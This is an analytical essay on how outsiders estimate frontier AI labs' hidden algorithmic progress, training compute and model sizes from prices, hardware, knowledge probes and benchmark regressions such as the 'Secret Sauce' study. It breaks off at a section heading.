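# Estimating undisclosed algorithmic progress at frontier AI labs from prices, hiring and benchmark scores

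## What is hidden, and how algorithmic progress is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to build models, as opposed to growth in the amount of computation they pay for. It includes new network architectures, better training procedures and, on most definitions, better training data. Researchers used to follow it by reading papers. The leading commercial developers now publish a model's price and benchmark scores (results on standard tests), but not its size, its training data or the methods used to build it. When a new model is better than the last one, or just as good and much cheaper, people outside the company have to work out what changed.

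Calculation in this field is called compute and is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute is used to run it each time a customer sends a request. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) proposed measuring progress in methods by how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time. They used the performance of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 the best architecture reached the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

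Even in this clean case, the measured gain depends partly on how wastefully the old model's developers trained it. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If they had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a gain of 30x.

### What a score can reveal

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, described how to calculate what they called the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation compares the scores of two models trained with the same compute C, one using the old method and one using the new. It then estimates C′, the compute that the old method would have needed to match the new method's higher score. The gain is C′/C.

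Suppose the reference method needs 12 units of training compute to score 70 on some test. A new model scores 70, and its developer used 4 units. The gain is 12/4, or 3x over the reference method, and the new model's effective compute (its actual compute multiplied by the gain) is 12. In symbols, with G for the gain and f for the curve that links compute to capability under the reference method:

capability = f(C × G)

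An outsider who knows f from older models whose makers published their compute can infer from the score of 70 that C × G = 12, but cannot infer C or G separately. The score would be the same with 12 units of compute and no gain, 6 units and a gain of 2x, or 2 units and a gain of 6x. More benchmarks make the estimate of 12 less noisy but don't help separate compute from gain. That requires separate information about C, and any error in C causes an inverse error in G. For example, someone who overestimates the compute by a factor of two will underestimate the gain by a factor of two.

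The curve f is also a weak point, because the gain holds only relative to a family of models and a particular test. Davidson and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences. The tuning was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute at following instructions, but nothing on many standard language tests, and it used about 0.3% of the original training compute. Most of the techniques in their survey that developers apply after the main training run were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, typically for under 1% of the training cost. Capability can therefore change a lot while the compute figures barely change.

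### Four kinds of secret

A lab's "secret progress" can mean any of four things. One is a better training method, such as an optimiser or reinforcement-learning recipe that yields more capability per FLOP (G in the formula). Another is a cheaper way of running a finished model, which shows up in prices and need not change capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model more efficient if it needs less training or inference compute for the same performance. That definition is sensible, but outside estimates of progress need to separate the two kinds of efficiency, because a company can improve either without improving the other.

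A developer may also have better data or better training tasks, such as problems with worked answers from paid experts, or replicas of real websites on which a model practises. These raise G just as a new algorithm would. A developer may also have a stronger model that it has not released, perhaps built with a bigger training run and no new method. If it trains a small model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, and releases only the small one, outsiders will see unusually high capability for the compute and may wrongly credit a new discovery.

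Most of G is progress that all developers share. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the contribution of scale from shared progress and from the advantage specific to one firm, and the same split applies to the example above. If the 3x is relative to a 2023 method, and anyone who reads the literature can now get 2.5x over that method, the developer's undisclosed progress is 3/2.5, or 1.2x. Measuring against an old baseline therefore overstates the undisclosed progress of any competent lab.

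Algorithmic progress can also be divided into catch-up and frontier progress. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) defines catch-up progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the best capability so far. Measuring it means estimating, for example, what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with the compute of 2019. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers approximate it by training a series of small models with the old method and extrapolating to more compute.

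The rate of catch-up can differ a good deal from the rate of progress at the frontier. Followers catch up faster because they can distil the leader's model and know from its success that the result is possible. At the frontier, extra compute may bring diminishing returns, in which case more of the progress depends on better methods. This makes undisclosed progress hard to estimate, because undisclosed methods matter most at the frontier, while the measurable quantity is catch-up.

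### The 2024 estimate

The usual starting figure, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they had the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), the size of the training set and a score at predicting standard texts. They began from a known scaling law,

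L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and the rest are constants. Then they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from a later year thus behaves as if it were bigger and had read more. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to a growth rate for effective compute, and the fit says that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the conference version Ho and colleagues gave a wider range, a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. In yearly terms that runs from 1.5x to 64x.

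The central rate compounds to a 22,000x gain from 2014 to 2023, a period in which physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. However, Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data, and they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute. They also warned that new methods and bigger training runs had tended to arrive together, which makes their contributions hard to separate, and that their model cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data.

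The estimate has two further limits as a guide to hidden progress. It includes only models whose developers disclosed enough to enter the dataset, so it mainly describes open research before 2024. It also represents methods only by calendar year, which assumes that all labs are equally efficient on a given date and leaves no way to capture one developer's secret advances. Anson Ho, writing later in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, concedes that an assumption of this kind in one of his own papers is "clearly false". He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting it might reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. If the labs with the best methods also train the biggest models, a statistical fit can easily mistake the effect of better methods for the effect of scale, or the reverse.

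### Whether one yearly factor means anything

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is now higher, around 10x a year counting training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. (Newer estimates from benchmark data range about as widely.) He also gives a good reason for doubting it. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look that different. Either the rate is wrong or it includes something besides new algorithms.

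Some of the measured algorithmic progress may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations gave gains of less than 2x each, and their combined gain was 7.9x, well below the 21.7x product of the separate gains. The exception was the move from the LSTM, the standard language architecture until 2017, to the Transformer, which nearly all current models use. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, and its advantage grows with scale. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 compute budget, they estimate a total gain of 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale: the Transformer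 and a corrected rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

If a lab trains modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and increases its compute budget every year without inventing anything, its measured progress depends on the baseline. The gain over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, a yearly growth rate of zero. To an outsider using an old baseline, the lab's methods would therefore appear to improve each time it built a bigger cluster.

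These results are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the LSTM curve extends about five orders of magnitude past its last data point, and the exact multipliers are sensitive to its slope. The general pattern does have some support elsewhere. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for the same Epoch AI newsletter, distinguishes compute-independent methods, which help at any size, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until the model is large. He and his colleagues tested three compute-independent methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of 3.5x. For compute-dependent methods, chiefly the Transformer and its derivatives, he takes estimates of 10x to 50x or more from the literature.

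One of his examples is multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that appeared in 2019. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant, but it became standard once models grew. A lab with large clusters can therefore learn that a method works while everyone else, testing it at small scale, sees no reason to adopt it. The lab would keep some of this advantage even if the method were published.

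The other candidate is data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), points out that Alibaba's recent model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to training sets that developers now build around the skills that benchmarks test. He says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, but he proposes settling the question by training old and new architectures on both old and new data, at fixed compute, to see where the gains come from.

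For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran an experiment in September 2026 that combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x improvement and better recipes gave 3.7x. The joint improvement was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well below the 44x that comes from multiplying the two separate improvements.

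That is decent evidence for Millidge at small scale. It is much less clear whether it holds at the frontier, and Patel and Han give reasons on both sides. Small models have little capacity, so careful filtering may help them more than large ones. But the experiment used only public text, mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and left out expert-written and synthetic data, which are probably where a closed lab would have a private advantage. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, adds that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

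Distillation also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute and leave out the teacher's, so the result looks like an efficiency gain of thirty-fold or more. Developers who already have a teacher do save compute, but distillation doesn't raise the best capability anyone has reached, so it belongs to catch-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the newer statistical estimates, excludes distilled models for this kind of reason, though an analyst can exclude only those that developers disclose or others identify.

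Steven Byrnes takes a sceptical view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He sorts progress into improvements to the core learning algorithm, tricks that let models handle long texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data (including distillation), and changes, such as reasoning training, that no efficiency figure captures. He credits the core algorithm with the Transformer, the corrected scaling rule, and perhaps a further 10x in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. Several popular estimates seem to agree on a gain of a few-fold each year, but he thinks this is a coincidence, because some concern training, while another, of 3x a year, concerns inference and mostly reflects distillation.

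He also describes how a company might count the same gain twice. Suppose the company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys many more, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Inside the company that work looks like a 1.5x improvement in method, but an outsider would see only more compute at the same utilisation. Multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in chips therefore counts the gain twice.

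Byrnes says that he has no experience training language models, and his numbers are rough guesses, but his sanity check is still useful. Nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, where GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes splits this 600-fold fall into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from hardware-specific tuning and 8x from data. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on what counts as an algorithm. It is 1.9x a year if everything except cheaper hardware counts (100x in total), and under 1.3x a year if only learning algorithms do.

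The measurements still have some value, but readers can compare two yearly factors only if they know the baseline, the range of compute and what is included for each. People usually quote the familiar 3x without these details.

### Who needs the number

Forecasters need the frontier rate to work out how soon a given budget will buy a given capability. Ho mentions that Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast, which gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated progress in methods. Forecasters also want to know whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up further progress. If past gains came largely from scaling up a few old ideas, research effort alone has produced less progress than their models assume.

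Governments care more about catch-up, which determines how long a capability stays limited to a few actors. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and Josephson notes that compute-independent methods can produce significant capability below any such threshold. He expects export controls on chips to hold back compute-dependent methods but not compute-independent ones. Official assessments have been slow to move beyond the older literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study.

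A rival lab has the most practical interest in the split between C and G. If it has 4 units of compute and its competitor's model performs as if it were trained on 12, it needs to know whether the competitor bought 12 units or found a method that gets three times as much from each unit. In the first case it has to raise money for chips, and in the second it has to discover the method or hire somebody who knows it.

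## Estimating a closed model's size and training compute from outside

To separate better methods from bigger training runs, an analyst needs an estimate of training compute that isn't based on the model's performance. Inferring progress from prices also requires an estimate of the model's size, because the cost of generating text depends heavily on how many parameters the chips have to process. A company that halves its price may simply have released a model half the size.

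The "size" of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters, which limit how much it can store, or its active parameters, which are used to process a given token and determine most of the computation. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, has about a trillion total parameters but only about 30 billion active ones. Most outside clues help to estimate one of these numbers but are little help with the other.

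### Chips, money and tokens

The most direct method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the utilisation (the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice). Suppose a lab trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 8.64 million seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

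At 30% utilisation the answer would be a quarter lower. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's top speed, could nearly double it.

Outsiders who don't know how many chips a lab used can estimate training compute from the cost of the run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative cost of about $200 million for the main training run of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025. At a rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour, that buys 80 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. However, a footnote in the essay suggests that the true cost was only slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, which would roughly double the compute estimate.

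Company accounts are an even less precise guide to a single model's training compute. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". It assumed the second item was half of a two-year cost, which gives a total of $5 billion. If the cost were spread over four years instead, the total would be $7 billion. Labs spend most of such a budget on experiments, and a $200 million training run would be at most 4% of it. Similarly, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but that doesn't show how much went into any one Claude model.

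Building permits, power contracts and satellite pictures can show how many chips a data centre could run. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can power roughly 70,000. A lab also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the site's capacity is weak evidence of the size of a particular run. A run can also exceed one site's capacity. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so training had to span several.

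A separate method needs no information about hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it, so

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *how to update if pre training is dead* applies this method to DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and gets about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the original R1. The two estimates are close because DeepSeek disclosed its parameter and token counts, which a closed lab withholds.

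Without disclosure, estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by about a factor of ten. The same commenter puts it at 100 to 200 times the compute of the DeepSeek model, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over thirty times what $200 million would buy. Its figures for large proprietary models come from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai, the only source its three authors knew of. They acknowledge the uncertainty, repeat the analysis without those 16 models, and still find that compute is the main driver of frontier performance.

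Epoch AI keeps a database of models and states how uncertain its values are. According to its *Data on AI Models*, a "Confident" value is accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. Its *Changelog* defines these ranges as 90% intervals. A speculative entry of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore have an interval from 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which contains every figure for GPT-4.5 above.

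Some well-known comparisons between models rest on rough estimates of training compute. Epoch AI puts the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its figure for DeepSeek-R1. It calls the o1 number a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. Anyone who uses the tenfold gap to measure DeepSeek's efficiency is relying on those assumptions.

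### Generation speed

To produce a token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, and when they serve few users at once, this takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a single chip running a model with 50 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, can generate at most about 67 tokens a second for one user. Four chips that share the reading could reach the same speed with 200 billion active parameters, if they lost no time communicating. An outsider who can measure the speed but doesn't know the number of chips therefore can't tell which size the model is.

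The provider also chooses how fast to run the model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats this as choosing the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests they process together) to minimise the wait for a given cost per token. In a simplified version, the fastest service costs only about three times the minimum set by the arithmetic. The paper calls this unrealistic because real systems cover a much wider range of costs. A provider may well run a model slowly to save money if customers don't need the speed, and the model will then look bigger than it is.

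Comparing models from the same company is safer, since they probably run on similar hardware. Epoch AI infers from running speeds that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Academics have also used APIs to recover some architectural dimensions of commercial models.

### The circular estimate

If chips, tokens and speed are all uncertain, an analyst can instead estimate compute from how much a model of that quality would normally need. This may be reasonable for estimating compute, but the estimate can't then be used to measure efficiency. In the earlier example, a model scores 70 with 4 units of compute, where the reference method needs 12. An analyst who doesn't know the model used 4 would estimate 12 and calculate a gain of 12/12, or 1x, however efficient the developer had been.

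The problem is harder to spot when an estimate rests only partly on a benchmark score, as when someone reasons that a model must have used more compute than GPT-4 because it is plainly better. Once the estimate is in a dataset, it is hard to tell apart from a measurement.

People can make the same mistake with prices. Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5* point out that it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, and suggest that this probably reflects its size. That seems plausible, but nobody can then use the inferred size to work out OpenAI's profit margin, because inferring size from price already requires an assumption about the margin.

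*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) quantifies how badly ordinary benchmarks mislead as a guide to model size. Among 30 open-weight models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed number of parameters. At that rate, a 33-billion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier. An analyst who judged size by that test would mistake better training for more parameters. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the drift was 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had usable scores.

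### Recall as a clue to total size

Li's own method builds on that difference. A model can reason its way to the answer of a physics problem, but it can't deduce the year in which a small museum opened. It has to store the fact, and earlier research suggests that networks hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of them about founding years or the specialities of little-known computer scientists, and put them to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The results roughly follow a line,

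accuracy = α × log10(N) + β

where N is the number of parameters and each tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds its accuracy on the line and reads off N. In mixture-of-experts models, accuracy tracks total parameters better than active ones.

Li tested the line by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of them and within a factor of three for 86%. The worst predictions were about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Release date made no detectable difference at a given size, so better training methods don't seem to inflate the estimates as they do with GPQA.

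The estimates for closed models are less reliable. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found that it rounded negative tier scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so inflated the size estimates for the largest models. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

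Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the choice of open models. The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That band may still be too narrow, because hardly any of the open models exceed a trillion parameters, so there is little data to support the fitted line beyond that size. Sturb and LawrenceC still think the basic idea is sound, and the finding about release dates held up in all their checks.

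Refusals cause a different error by making a model look smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of the questions correctly and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. On Li's line, that drop would correspond to a model more than twenty times smaller. But on one of the harder tiers, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The estimate for Claude Opus likewise falls from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Estimates for models that often decline to answer are therefore better read as lower bounds.

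Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's size from its recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. The test uses fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, and counts how often the model supplies the correct next word. For all 19 dense open models (those that use all their parameters on every token), the predicted size was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound, which held for all 16 open models but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

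| Closed model | Li: estimate (90% band) | Nikolić: point estimate | Nikolić: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68–6.9) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.50–5.1) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 trillion (0.24–2.5) | 563 billion | 405 billion |

For the two Claude models the point estimates agree within a factor of two, but for GPT-4.1 they differ by a factor of 18. Two explanations are possible, though both are speculative. GPT-4.1 may be a very sparse mixture-of-experts model, whose size Nikolić's point estimates could understate because they assume a dense network. They put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro at 198 billion parameters, when it has a trillion. The gap may also arise because GPT-4.1 almost never declines a question, so it gets credit for some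 lucky guesses under Li's current scoring.

### Models with published training hours

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, offer a rare look at how a mostly closed lab builds its models. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger one has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. The card gives the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens".

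At 40% utilisation, 2.1 million hours amount to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By the token formula, a model with 5.1 billion active parameters would have to train on about 100 trillion tokens to use that much. If it trained on 15 trillion, like DeepSeek's, it used under 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chips averaged only about 6% of their top speed. Very sparse models do tend to keep chips less busy, and some of the hours may have been spent on reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating text. So even an outsider who knows the chip, the hours and both parameter counts is left with compute estimates that differ more than sixfold.

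DeepSeek disclosed more about V3, the base model for R1. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million hours of initial training on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. The token formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is equivalent to running the chips at 34% of their top 16-bit speed. An estimate based only on the hours and an assumed 40% of that speed would have been less than 20% too high. But DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, and assuming 40% of the 8-bit speed would have made the estimate more than double the token formula's result.

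These cases suggest that the arithmetic works well when the inputs are known. They are weaker evidence about estimates for closed models, where analysts have to guess the inputs.

### GPT-5 and the closed models of 2026

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Without disclosed figures, many people had assumed that each new GPT used more compute than the last. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the initial run on a huge body of text, as on the training that follows. New techniques for training models to reason then made the later stage far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a lab could now get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training match the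 performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.

This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models are slower to experiment on, suitable training tasks take time to build, and competitors were pressing. This is a plausible reason for the choice, but weak evidence that OpenAI made it. The tenfold saving is also based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

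The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The total would be higher if the analyst also counted the compute used for any larger model that generated training data for GPT-5. GPT-5 could therefore look very efficient or fairly ordinary, depending on which compute the analyst includes.

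In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, because labs could not keep expanding reasoning training so quickly without it taking over the budget. This forecast can't substitute for an estimate of the compute actually used.

Li and Nikolić give sizes for closed models released in 2026, but not training compute. Documented compute estimates are harder to find, and the sizes are a poor substitute. Suppose GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters. Pre-training would have taken about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if a thirtieth of them are active and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^26 if a tenth are active and it trained on 60 trillion. This twelvefold range excludes both the tenfold width of Li's size band and the compute used for reasoning training, which is no longer small enough to ignore.

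## Benchmark scores set against training compute

With even rough compute figures for many models, an analyst can look for developers whose scores are higher than their compute would predict. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026), using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Each model has a score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and a compute figure from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

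Most of the 809 models are open-weight models from a leaderboard that the model-hosting site Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Many share a base model, because people tune existing models and upload the results. The 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally give a tuned model the compute of its base, so any benefit from the tuning counts as efficiency. They exclude reasoning models, which use a lot of extra compute while answering, because the data don't include that compute.

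### From a score to a compute factor

The regression splits each model's score into five terms:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log10(c) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and c is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which suits test scores because extra compute raises a middling score more than a nearly perfect one. The fitted slope β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

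The period term represents shared progress and takes one of three values, depending on whether a model was released up to September 2023, between then and June 2024, or later. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, has a separate value for each of ten well-known companies, measured relative to small developers. The remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

An effect in log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into compute. Suppose some effect adds d to a model's log-odds. They look for the factor M by which compute would have to grow to add the same amount:

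β × log10(M × c) = β × log10(c) + d

The term β × log10(c) cancels, which leaves β × log10(M) = d, or

M = 10^(d/β)

For models in the last period, the effect d is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical late-2024 model. This is the paper's estimate of shared progress, equivalent to about 3.4x a year. The effect for the middle period is slightly larger, at 0.702. This would mean that the whole field improved quickly until early 2024 and then not at all for nine months, which makes yearly rates from this regression rather fragile.

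The slope appears in the exponent, so a modest change in it has a big effect. With a slope of 0.467 instead of 0.789, the same 0.692 would mean a gain of 30x. Mertens and colleagues get the 0.467 slope when they look only at major developers' models with above-median compute, and shared progress for those models comes to 51x. For the same developers' smaller models, the slope is 1.096 and shared progress is 1.7x. Each of these subsamples has only 61 models. Noise in the compute figures tends to flatten a fitted slope, and the figures for large models are the noisiest, so the 51x may be partly an artefact.

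### How much belongs to the developer

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds, the developer about 14% and the period about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the groups of variables to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each group improves the fit. The headline range for the developer share is 14 to 18%, but the share reaches 34% in some subsamples of major developers.

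The paper's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. To calculate this, Mertens and colleagues take the highest-scoring model in a period, add up the terms of the equation, and work out how much of the total comes from compute. The share is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Compute can make up most of this total while explaining only a third of the variation across all models because the best models use so much more of it. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B.

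Below the frontier, Nvidia and Microsoft come out about 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek comes out only 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same company differ almost as much. Once the regression controls for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. At equal compute, that is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and scoring 35%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold.

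The 41x figure reflects real differences in training, but also specialisation, tuning towards the test, and errors in the compute figures. One surprisingly good model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has a method others lack.

The developer effect isn't a clean measure of secrets either. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, engineering skill and the use of teacher models as part of it, and several of the companies with positive effects publish much of what they do. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which they use to show how small a capable system can be, passes a score of 15% with 10^21.4 FLOP. The first model to pass that score, Google's Flan-UL2, used 10^23.1, about 50 times as much. But 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, very little for training from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling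 from it, and the figure leaves out the larger model's compute.

The effect is also a single number for the whole two and a half years. If a lab made an important algorithmic discovery in mid-2024, the regression would spread part of the advantage over all the lab's models and leave the rest in the model term.

### The closed labs

The estimates are weakest for the labs people most want to know about. OpenAI's effect is 0.805, which converts to about 10 times the compute efficiency of a small developer. Its standard error is 0.692, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.55 to 2.16. With the slope held fixed at 0.789, that interval converts to about 0.2 to 550 times a small developer's efficiency. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are similar.

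Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the slope. Closed models use several orders of magnitude more compute than small developers' models, and each tenfold increase adds to the error that a wrong slope causes in their predicted scores. A steeper slope would attribute more of OpenAI's scores to compute and less to OpenAI itself.

A comparison with small developers isn't very informative about a secret lead. The relevant comparison is with rivals, and those point estimates are close together. OpenAI is estimated to be 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic, 1.7 times as efficient as Google and 2.2 times as efficient as Meta, with xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI. Among large models only, the slope is flatter and OpenAI's estimated advantage over Meta rises to 31 times. This increase comes entirely from changing the set of models used to estimate the slope.

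The LifeArchitect.ai compute figures for closed models magnify errors in estimated model size. The site's author, Alan Thompson, starts each token estimate from his parameter estimate and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if he overestimates a model's size by a factor of three, he will overestimate its compute by a factor of about nine.

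If the training compute figures for OpenAI's models were all ten times too high, the regression would underestimate OpenAI's efficiency by the same factor. With the slope held fixed, correcting the error would raise the central estimate from about 10x to about 100x and OpenAI's lead over Meta from 2.2x to 22x.

### One uncertain figure worked through

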